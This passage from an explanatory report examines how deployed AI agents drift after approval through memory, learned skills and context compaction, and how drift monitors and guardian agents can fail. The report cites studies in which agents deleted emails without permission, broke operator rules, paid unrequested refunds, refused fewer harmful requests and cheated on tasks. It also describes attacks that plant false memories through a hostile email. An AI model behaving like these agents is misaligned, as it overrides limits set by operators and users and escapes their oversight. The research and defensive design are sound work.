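In the remaining 25% of cases after the three rounds, the agent neither refused nor fully complied. The model hadn't changed. If an operator had approved this agent on the condition that it refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, the agent would have stopped meeting that condition by fixing bugs.

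Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without considering whether it fits. When they added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, which undid only part of the damage. The study compared accumulated memory with an empty memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of having any long text about coding in the context.

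The same researchers studied agents that learn from feedback, writing 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had an invented history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one, earlier refunds had earned high ratings, and the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases when given the histories, while none of the seven models tested did so without them.

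The online shop's 1% limit is meant to prevent unrequested refunds. But the researchers deliberately chose histories in which the rewarded action would be wrong for the new request, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary history misleads an agent.

In a simulation closer to ordinary use, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Each test was a small sample, in which one request moved the measured rate by ten percentage points. Still, the result is a problem for an operator who plans to watch for a gradual decline, because a single experience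 was enough to cause the collapse and the earlier tests gave no warning.

Learned skills can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it for a riskier one. For example, it might write a tool to unpack archives and later use it on an archive with a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents handled the later task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent left out a check when it reused them. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove personal details from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

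This resembles a breach of scope non-expansion, one of the five invariants for stored state. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, likewise concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely.

The models in these experiments are now old (Qwen2.5-72B came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025), so the rates may be quite different for current agents. Chen and colleagues cite other work that gives some support for the direction of the effect. In that work, experience from harmless tasks reduced the safety of agents that use the web or act in physical or simulated environments.

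### Choosing which experiences to keep

Developers give agents memory because it can improve their work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that whether it does depends on what the agents keep. The study tested three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on computer networks. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples, then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding to memory.

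| What the agent stored | Patient records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new. With patient records, an agent that stored only correct results did about three times as well as the one that stored everything, and its memory was less than half the size.

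Xiong and colleagues explain this by what they call experience following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory grows, close matches become more common, so the agent copies its past outputs more closely. This helps when those outputs were right, but if one was wrong, the agent repeats the error, stores the new result, and may copy that as well.

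The researchers improved performance further by deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved and records that had led to poor results when it used them as examples. Together, selective adding and deleting improved performance by an average of ten percentage points over letting memory grow without restriction.

The strictest rule is hard to apply outside an experiment because it needs the correct answer. The researchers used it as a stand-in for a human reviewer who checks every result. Under the more practical rule, in which a language model decides what to store, the driving agent performed worse than it did when it stored nothing new.

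More importantly for runtime assurance, these experiments measured how well the agents did their tasks, not how safely they behaved. A filter that keeps successful experiences could easily keep dangerous ones. In the customer-service simulation, the unreasonable refund earned a high rating, so a filter based on ratings would have kept it. Chen and colleagues argue that an update's local success is evidence that it is useful but doesn't authorise reusing it more widely. A shop that wants to limit unrequested refunds would have to check whether each experience stayed within that limit, as well as whether it satisfied the customer.

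### Preferences that leak into unrelated work

An agent may also apply what it remembers of a user's habits to tasks where they don't belong. Suppose it has noted that a user likes to skim novels. Later, the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, and the merging tool offers a "quick" and a "comprehensive" check of the data. The agent should choose the comprehensive check, since the user's reading habits have no bearing on the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that such memories often push agents towards the worse setting.

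They tested eight models on 105 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The memories expressed one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, or a preference for acting without oversight. For each scenario, the researchers recorded the agent's choices with no memories, with neutral memories of similar length and form, and with memories that expressed the trait. They then calculated a degradation rate:

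*r* = (critical settings that changed for the worse) / (all critical settings)

Both rates use the choices made without memories as their baseline. Neutral memories produced rates of 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the model, while memories that expressed a trait produced rates of 0.38 to 0.83. Subtracting the neutral rate removes the effect of merely having memories in the context and leaves an increase of 0.33 to 0.78.

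These are worst-case figures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios, and an automated process tested them on GPT-5.2 and revised them over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. The memories sometimes shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, the effect was still 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4, so the shared words explain only part of it.

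Ordinary memory software didn't solve the problem. The researchers had a simulated user mention the preferences in conversation and let three widely used memory products select what to store and retrieve. The degradation rates stayed well above the neutral ones. The software often dropped the context in which a preference came up, so a remark about leisure became a general rule about how the user likes things done.

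To see what happens inside a model, Dabas and colleagues examined Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal calculations are open to inspection. As it processes text, a model represents its current state at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers told the model to show a trait in all its tool calls, then told it to do the opposite, and recorded the activations just before it chose a critical setting. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v* that corresponds to the trait:

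*v* = average(*a* | told to show the trait) − average(*a* | told to do the opposite)

They then measured how far a set of memories moved the activations in that direction, compared with having no memories:

shift = (*a* with memories − *a* without memories) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Memories that expressed a trait produced a larger shift than neutral ones for all five traits. So the model responded to a remark about someone's private life partly as if it were an instruction. In 66 cases where memories had led to a wrong setting, the researchers pushed the activations the opposite way. This restored the correct setting in 49 of them, which is good evidence that the shift causes the errors, at least in this model.

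The finding may also explain why a warning in the prompt gave only partial protection. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones, its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07. The memories remained in the context, where they could still influence the choice.

Removing irrelevant memories beforehand is a stronger remedy. A filter that used a second, smaller model removed every harmful memory from the 105 scenarios, where personal and professional matters are easy to tell apart. It did worse in 50 cases where judging relevance took some thought. For instance, a note that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues against eating meat, is relevant to a request for a meal plan. Across these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3%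 of the irrelevant ones. A stricter filter would probably lose even more useful information.

The researchers also scanned the published descriptions of 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings that memories might affect. They tested 50 flagged tools and 50 others, using scenarios written for the purpose, and induced errors in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, the agent made a software project public instead of private, even though the project was subject to American health-privacy law. These errors all occurred in a test environment, and Dabas and colleagues do not estimate how often they happen in practice. If a setting has only one acceptable value, an operator can avoid the risk by hard-coding that value instead of letting the model choose.

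### Facts that have gone out of date

A note that was true when the agent saved it can later become false. Suppose the online shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The refund agent's notes may include the old period, the new one, and a customer's return deadline that the agent calculated from the old one. To answer the customer correctly, the agent has to use the new period and recalculate the deadline.

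Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, tested whether agents fail to track changing facts even when they have all the relevant information. They used an existing set of questions about long conversations, in a version that rules out retrieval failures by putting all the necessary evidence in the context. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families both attributed 16 of those errors (about 5% of all questions) to using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators attributed fewer errors to this cause.

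Outdated or incomplete facts accounted for 10 of 14 errors on questions that combined several conversations, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a single updated fact. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent may learn an updated fact, such as a new return period, and still overlook what follows from it.

The researchers then built a harder test, StateMemBench, with 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance. A program tracks every change in a scenario and calculates the correct answer. It also calculates the answer an agent would give if it made a particular mistake, such as trusting the value that comes up most often or failing to recalculate a total. Some scenarios instead test whether an agent wrongly revises an old decision that still stands.

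With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the best existing method gave the current answer 20.5% of the time. Putting the whole conversation in the context gave it 14.9% of the time. The scores are low partly because nearly every scenario contains a trap, and they don't measure how often agents use outdated facts in everyday work.

Fan and colleagues raised the score to 36.3% with StateMem, their own method, which records how facts depend on one another. When a new fact replaces an old one, StateMem marks the old one as superseded and stops showing it to the model. It also flags everything the agent derived from the old fact for review. In the shop's case, it would flag the customer's deadline because the deadline depends on the return period.

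They also added a simpler version of this method to six existing systems for memory and retrieval, and the share of current answers rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. Some of the gain came from giving the model more text. When they controlled for length and cost, the way the method organised the facts accounted for 15 to 32 points.

### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Business Insider reported the story on 23 February. This is a first-hand account of an agent in real use, but one incident can't show how common such failures are, and a social media post is weak evidence of the cause.

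In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce the same result as the incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything.

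Losing the instruction during compaction made the agent much more likely to delete emails without permission. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent still deleted emails in two of these (8%). It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13.

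*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a larger test of rules, with seven models and 1,323 runs. In each run, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then did a long stretch of harmless work before a user asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while the full rule was in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rate, at 59%, while GLM-5.1 had no violations.

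The missing rule explains the difference better than the length of the conversation does. Agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept (90 runs), but broke 38% of those it had dropped (315 runs). When Chen ran GLM-5.1 on a long conversation without compaction, it broke no rules. With a summary that left out the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. When he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

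Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 committed no violations in the main test, where it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rules in 53% of runs when it used summaries written by DeepSeek. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore lose a validated property without changing the model that runs the agent.

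Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside emails, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, by only 6 points, probably because models learn those norms in training and don't need a reminder. Tests of general safety could therefore miss the problem. The shop's refund limit of 100 euros is a company-specific rule, and no model could know such an arbitrary number from training.

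Where the operator puts a rule also matters. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that many agent frameworks preserve during compaction. The increase was 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

These rates depend heavily on how much the software shortens the context. Chen deliberately used a tight limit. When he varied it, 15-word summaries retained the rule 23% of the time and led to violations in 28% of runs, while 300-word summaries retained it 88% of the time and led to violations in 7%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

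The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. In Chen's version, the software stores each rule separately and puts it back word for word after every compaction. This eliminated violations in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It works only for rules that somebody has stated clearly enough to copy. Chen also found that a message falsely presented as coming from the operator still led agents to ignore a stored rule in 17% of runs. Wang and colleagues automated the first step by having a small model read each user message and list any instructions that should persist. The list retained at least 90% of these instructions in each of three kinds of conversation, while ordinary summaries retained 1% to 12% on average.

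Compaction preserved more instructions in recorded sessions with real users than in constructed tests. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions in which people had worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and identified 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred. The summaries kept 81% of them according to a judge model, and about 75% according to a stricter judge. The comparable average in the constructed tests of Wang and colleagues was 17%. Some of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations on other subjects and used mostly smaller, open models.

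However, in real sessions the summaries mainly lost the instructions that matter most for assurance. They dropped 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37% of those about what to leave alone, but only 6% of those about what to build. A coding agent can recover much of what it was told to build from the files it has already written, but a request to leave a certain file alone may appear only in the conversation.

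An agent that loses a rule also won't necessarily break it. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, and checked for violations between one compaction and the next. The agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

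The contrast with Chen's 38% makes sense if a violation through compaction has three requirements:

P(violation) = P(the summary drops the rule) × P(an occasion to break it arises) × P(the agent then breaks it)

In his tests, a user always asked for the forbidden action, so the second probability was 1. In ordinary work it may be small, and it varies between deployments. A refund agent receives requests for large refunds every day, so it would often have occasion to break its limit. A coding agent might work for weeks before it has any reason to touch the one file it should leave alone.

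An operator who monitors only the quality of an agent's work could miss the loss of rules during compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction came early or late, even though their summaries of the program-building task left out an average of 0.5 and 1.8, respectively, of the three rules against cheating.

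## What counts as drift

Engineers use "drift" to mean new notes in an agent's memory, a change in how the agent acts, or a violation of a rule it used to follow. These changes often occur together, as with the coding agent that collected strategies and then refused fewer harmful requests. But an operator who treats them as the same may raise alarms over harmless notes and overlook a broken rule.

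### Drift in state, behaviour and compliance

Let *s*₀ be the agent's state at approval and *s*ₙ its state now. Let P₀(*a* | *x*) be the probability, at approval, that the agent takes action *a* when it receives input *x*, and let Pₙ(*a* | *x*) be the same probability now. The agent has drifted from its approval baseline

- in state, if *s*ₙ ≠ *s*₀
- in behaviour, if Pₙ(*a* | *x*) ≠ P₀(*a* | *x*) for some input *x* and action *a*
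- in compliance, if a validated property held at approval and does not hold now

The definition of behaviour uses probabilities because a model's output varies. It also keeps the input fixed, so if the online shop's refund agent pays more refunds in January because customers are returning Christmas presents, its behaviour hasn't drifted.

| What happens to the refund agent | State | Behaviour | Validated properties |
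|---|---|---|---|
| It saves a note about a discontinued kettle and never retrieves it | Changed | Same | Hold |
| The provider updates the model, and the agent's replies become longer | Same | Changed | Hold |
| The shop stops allowing refunds on headphones, but nobody tells the agent | Same | Same | "The agent pays only refunds that shop policy allows" fails |
| It copies a card number into a note and never retrieves it | Changed | Same | "The agent stores no card numbers" fails |

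The headphones example is possible because a property can refer to something outside the agent, in this case the shop's policy. A program that compared the agent's memory with a copy from the day of approval would report both the kettle and the card number, but nothing for the headphones.

### The SSGM framework

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework for agents that rewrite their own memories, and distinguishes three kinds of drift.

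Semantic drift occurs when repeated summarising distorts what the agent has stored. In one example, a user says that he likes mildly spicy food. One summary changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting chicken wings with ghost pepper. Procedural drift occurs when an agent settles on a poor method, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program, and keeps reusing it. Goal drift occurs when the agent's behaviour moves away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory.

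The first two are changes in stored state and goal drift is a change in behaviour, but Lam and colleagues measure semantic drift against the truth rather than the approval baseline. A memory could grow from nothing to ten thousand accurate notes without any semantic drift, while an agent approved with a false note in its memory would have semantic drift on its first day.

Their formula for semantic drift compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Let *E*(*M*) be the embedding of the agent's current memory and *E*(*K*) the embedding of a trusted reference record. The drift is

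*δ* = 1 − similarity(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

where the similarity is the cosine that memory software uses for retrieval. If the two embeddings point in the same direction, *δ* is 0. If they are at right angles, it is 1, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 2.

### Two sentences that differ by "not"

Suppose the trusted record contains "Refunds above 100 euros need approval" and the agent's memory contains "Refunds above 100 euros do not need approval". The memory reverses the rule, so *δ* should be large, but research on embeddings suggests that it would be close to zero.

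*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and its negation. The negation had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the original, and the paraphrase 0.82 to 0.95. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight models and tied with it in the other. The SSGM formula would give the negation a drift of 0.03 to 0.07 and the paraphrase a drift of 0.05 to 0.18.

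The models did better in Cao's larger test. When people had rated two sentences as almost equivalent, the models placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases. For pairs people had rated only roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

The same formula did badly in a system already in use. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a drift guard that raised an alarm when *δ* exceeded 0.4. The guard caught none of the 56 test edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and the largest *δ* was 0.17. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, produced a *δ* of 0.04. The guard was especially poor at ranking edits that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should". This weakness matters for a shop whose main rule is a limit of 100 euros.

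Frias traces the problem to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. When he compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same amount of wording with the original, the two strongest embedding models could usually tell them apart. But putting one of those models into the guard did not fix the problem, because the edits it had to classify still differed in how much wording they changed. The audit covered one deployed guard and small sets of test sentences, all from one project, so other guards may do better.

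The problem is worse for a whole memory, because one false note is a small part of it. Lam and colleagues do not specify how to embed a whole memory, but suppose the software averages the embeddings of 1,000 notes, all but one of which match the trusted record exactly. If the remaining note has been reversed and has a similarity of 0.95 with the original, *δ* for the whole memory would normally be below one in a million.

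The formula also needs a trusted record. Lam and colleagues treat the true record as an ideal and suggest approximating it with a log of raw observations that nobody can alter. Such a log would preserve the remark about mildly spicy food, so the software could correct the later exaggerations. But the log records what people told the agent, which may be false. If a customer lies about a broken parcel, the lie goes into the log, and an agent that remembers it word for word has a *δ* of zero. The log also keeps facts that are out of date.

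### What SSGM's authors propose and whether it works

SSGM has three main controls. A gate rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts. A retrieval filter removes memories that are stale or that the user has no right to see. The software also periodically corrects the agent's working memory against the unalterable log.

If the shop had made the 100-euro limit a core fact, the gate would block a note that 500-euro refunds need no approval. It would let "loves very spicy food" through unless somebody had protected the original preference, so that error would remain until the periodic correction.

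Lam and colleagues offer a theorem about how much the correction helps. If each rewrite adds at most *ε* of drift, the total after *T* rewrites is at most *Tε*. Correcting the memory every *N* rewrites limits the drift to about *Nε* plus whatever the correction leaves behind. With *ε* = 0.002, a thousand uncorrected rewrites could bring *δ* to its maximum of 2, while correcting after every 50 would keep the accumulated part at or below 0.1. The theorem assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part. Lam and colleagues built no system and ran no experiments, and they end with three hypotheses for other researchers to test, including that these controls limit drift.

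### Rath's account of agent drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift mainly by behaviour, as a progressive decline in how agents act, decide and work together over long periods. It describes three kinds. In what it calls semantic drift, outputs move away from the task's original intent, as when a financial agent's reports gradually put more emphasis on opportunities than on risks. In coordination drift, several agents work together less well. In behavioural drift, an agent adopts strategies that it did not use at first.

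To measure all this, he proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 components in four groups. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable, and the index is a weighted average of the group means:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

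Because the index averages its components, it can hide a failure in one of them. One component is how often people have to override or correct the agent, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator". It makes up a third of the last group, which has a weight of 0.20. If its score fell to 0 while the other components stayed at 1, the index would be 1 − 0.20/3 ≈ 0.93, far above the alarm threshold. No single component can bring the index below 0.90. The baseline is also weak, because the first 20 interactions may already contain faults. A refund agent that ignored the approval rule from the start could score as stable as long as it kept doing so.

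Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, semantic drift affected nearly half of agents by 600 interactions, and task success was 50.6% in drifting systems compared with 87.3% in stable ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. Lam and colleagues cite his paper in support of goal drift, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

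### A learned preference and a changed law

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for store credit instead of money, and the agent saves this preference and offers her credit next time. Its state and behaviour have changed, but it still has all its validated properties. The shop gave the agent a memory for this purpose. Even so, Rath's index could fall slightly, because the agent now uses its payment tool differently. Lam and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their gate, which might reject a customer's new address because it contradicts the old one. They consider distinguishing drift from a legitimate update to be an open problem.

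*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, leaves part of this judgement to people. Its monitor embeds the reasoning an agent writes before it acts and measures its distance from the reasoning in certified test runs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. If the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or the review takes too long, the system suspends the agent. A small, legitimate change therefore leads only to a review, but a large one leads to suspension even if it is an improvement, because the distance doesn't measure whether a change is good.

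For the store credit, it matters more whether the approval allowed such a change. If the shop's change plan permits notes about how customers want their refunds, the note is a permitted change, and the shop only has to make sure the agent applies it only to this customer.

The law can also change while the agent's state and behaviour stay as they were at approval. Suppose a new law gives customers 30 days to return goods instead of 14, and the agent keeps telling them they have 14. Whether it has lost a validated property depends on how the property is worded. "The agent tells customers that they have 14 days" still holds, but "The agent tells customers the legal return period" does not. The second wording is closer to what the shop wants, but checking it requires looking at the law as well as the agent.

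Learned skills have the same weakness, since a procedure that worked when the agent saved it may fail after an outside service changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts such a change as drift only if it breaks something the skill depends on. For example, a change to a software version counts if the skill has an instruction to install that version, but not if the version only appears in a comment. Checks that reacted to any changed value had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The paper's system, SkillGuard, raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, but even with the best model it missed about a quarter of the known drifts. The shop could similarly record which law or policy each stored rule depends on and check those for changes.

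### A bad memory that passes every test

Suppose an attacker's email leads the agent to save the note "Orders from the autumn catalogue have approval for refunds of any size". None of the shop's tests mentions the autumn catalogue, so the agent passes them all.

By the definition above, the agent's behaviour has already drifted, because it would now respond differently to a request about the catalogue. Nobody has seen the change because nobody has made such a request. The agent still complies with the approval rule if the rule covers only the refunds paid so far, but not if it also covers what the agent would do when asked. An operator who wants assurance about future behaviour has to use the broader reading.

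More tests may not help much. If one request in 2,000 concerns the catalogue, 500 tests drawn at random from ordinary requests would all miss it with probability (1 − 1/2000)^500 ≈ 0.78, and an attacker can choose an even rarer subject. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines memory drift by the effect of a memory on an agent's actions and results, and cites attacks of this kind, in which planted memories become active only in later sessions or on sensitive topics. Comparing the agent's memory with the approval baseline would reveal the note at once, but it might be one of ten thousand new notes, and somebody would have to recognise it as false.

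### Fixed and moving baselines

An agent can also change so slowly that no weekly check finds anything. Suppose that at approval the refund agent grants 60% of requests in a standard mix of cases, and that this share rises by one percentage point a week. The shop raises an alarm if the share moves more than three points from a baseline, which can be either the previous week's share (a moving baseline) or the share at approval (a fixed baseline).

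| Week | Share of requests granted | Change from previous week | Change from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 4 | 64% | 1 point | 4 points (alarm) |
| 13 | 73% | 1 point | 13 points (alarm) |
| 26 | 86% | 1 point | 26 points (alarm) |

The moving baseline never produces an alarm, and lowering its threshold to one point would cause too many false ones. If the shop measures the share on 2,000 fresh cases each week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone, so the alarm would go off in about half of all weeks even if the agent never changed.

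A longer comparison period detects slower drift. If the share rises by *d* points a week and the shop compares it with the average of the previous *k* weeks, the gap is *d*(*k* + 1)/2. With *d* = 1, the gap is 2.5 points for four weeks and 3.5 points for six, so the six-week average would set off the alarm. But for any *k*, a slow enough drift never sets off the alarm. Even with a full year's average, the share could rise by 0.1 points a week undetected.

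CUSUM, a standard engineering method for detecting slow changes, adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to matter. It depends on normal fluctuations staying much the same over time. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested it on agents that detect anomalies with a learned model of their surroundings, where these fluctuations change, and found a false-alarm rate above 95% without any drift. A refund rate on a standard mix of cases might suit the method better.

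Fixed baselines go out of date. If the shop relaxes its refund policy and now wants the agent to grant 75% of requests, a comparison with the original 60% will set off the alarm every week. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector became worse at telling an airline agent's failures from its successes after a change in how the agent generated its outputs. Building a new reference from trusted runs of the changed agent restored the detector's performance. But it is hard for an operator to know which runs to trust, and a reference built from drifting behaviour makes the drift look normal.

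One solution is to let the baseline move only when somebody decides it should. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal, the baseline for the riskiest agents comes from at least 500 certified runs, and human reviewers must have accepted the reasoning in at least a tenth of them. The monitor compares the latest runs with this fixed baseline. A new model or a changed prompt invalidates the baseline, and the agent has to pass validation again before it gets a new one. In a test on 17 simulated agents, the monitor flagged all seven that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But the embeddings were artificial and the drift was large, so the test provides little evidence about slow change in a real agent.

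Even deliberate updates can let slow drift through. If the shop reviewed the refund agent every 13 weeks and accepted its current behaviour as the new baseline each time, it would approve baselines of 73%, then 86%, then 99%. The reviewer needs to see the original figure as well as the last one. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a drift monitor that learns from users' feedback. Before the monitor adopts a new set of reference examples, the software evaluates it alongside the original set.

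### Which changes should end an approval

The Singapore Consensus calls for developers and deployers to be able to distinguish an agent that is "the same as when it was validated" from one that has drifted. Read literally, this standard counts every agent with long-term memory as drifted as soon as it saves a note. It also counts the agent with the outdated return period as unchanged, although that agent misinforms customers. Principle 7 only requires that the validated properties still hold. The two standards agree only if "the same" means the same in the validated respects. That is probably the intended meaning, since the Singapore Consensus expects agents to retain information across sessions.

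Still, the literal reading, in which any change is grounds for a new approval, has advantages. Software can detect a change in stored files very reliably by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents, and comparing it with the one from approval. Nobody has to foresee which changes will matter, and the false note about the autumn catalogue would trigger a review before it did any harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply this rule to an agent's main prompt, and their system suspends the agent if the hash doesn't match.

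The rule suits prompts and models better than memory. If an agent saves 200 notes a day and the approval tests take ten minutes, testing after every note would take 33 hours of testing a day. Testing in batches would be feasible, but the agent would work with unapproved notes until each batch was tested. If each batch also needed a person's signature, reviewers would probably start signing without reading. The rule would still not trigger a test for the new law on returns, because nothing in the agent has changed.

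The alternative is to end the approval only when the agent loses a validated property. The shop approved the refund agent because it had certain properties, so the approval remains justified as long as the agent keeps them. The agent can learn what customers prefer without being approved again, and the shop can focus its monitoring on a short list of rules.

But this approach misses changes in properties that nobody thought to validate. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the agent becomes more generous to customers who write angrily than to those who write politely. All four of the shop's validated properties may still hold, even though the shop would probably not have approved an agent that behaves this way. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe a similar case in which an agent approves 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons, which someone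 could exploit with a new kind of application.

The shop could add a property about angry customers, but only after noticing the problem. It might notice by comparing the agent's behaviour with the approval baseline, even when no listed property has failed. For that, the shop needs to have kept the agent's answers from the approval tests, and some of those tests need to have included angry customers. A record that the agent passed 480 of 500 tests would not show that it now treats angry customers differently.

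## Detecting drift without relying on the agent's own report

Like the invoice agent with the false account number, the refund agent with the false note about the autumn catalogue would report that nothing was wrong, because it would answer from the memory that contains the error. To detect drift, the shop needs a monitor that uses evidence other than the agent's own report.

### What independence requires

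In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), all at IBM, propose running "guardian agents" alongside the main agent to monitor it. The software around the main agent records that agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls, confidence and results. Some guardians apply fixed rules to this record, while others look for unusual patterns or compare the agent's current goals with its declared ones. In a hospital, for example, a guardian would step in if an agent that should be summarising one patient's record began querying the whole database.

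Khan and colleagues argue that guardians free oversight from the agent's self-reporting, but their design does so only in part, because the recorded goals, plans and confidence are text that the agent itself produced. The refund agent would record that it plans to pay an approved refund, and a guardian comparing that plan with the agent's goals would find nothing wrong. The design also signs each entry cryptographically, which can show that nobody altered the entry later but not that it was true. The tool call is better evidence, since the amount and the account number come from the request that the payment software received.

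A monitor can also depend on the agent in less obvious ways.

| What the monitor shares with the agent | What it may miss | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Errors that this model tends to make, such as accepting a forged approval | A different model or a fixed rule |
| The memory | Actions that a false note appears to justify | Access to the original records |
| The log | Actions that the agent's software failed to record | Records from the payment service or database |
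| The operator | Problems the operator would rather ignore, or an intruder who has the operator's password | Separate passwords, with alerts to someone outside the team |

Bhardwaj and colleagues found overlapping failures, which suggests that a guardian running on the refund agent's model might overlook the same errors as the agent. A fixed rule that checks payments against approvals avoids this problem, but it can only detect errors that somebody anticipated when writing it.

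*AGENTSAFE* contains a plan for testing the framework but no results. One of its example targets is to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. The plan includes 50 to 100 test scenarios, which is far too few to check this. Even 100 successes out of 100 would only rule out a reliability below about 97%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything below 99.9% would take about 3,000 consecutive successes.

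### Repeating the approval tests

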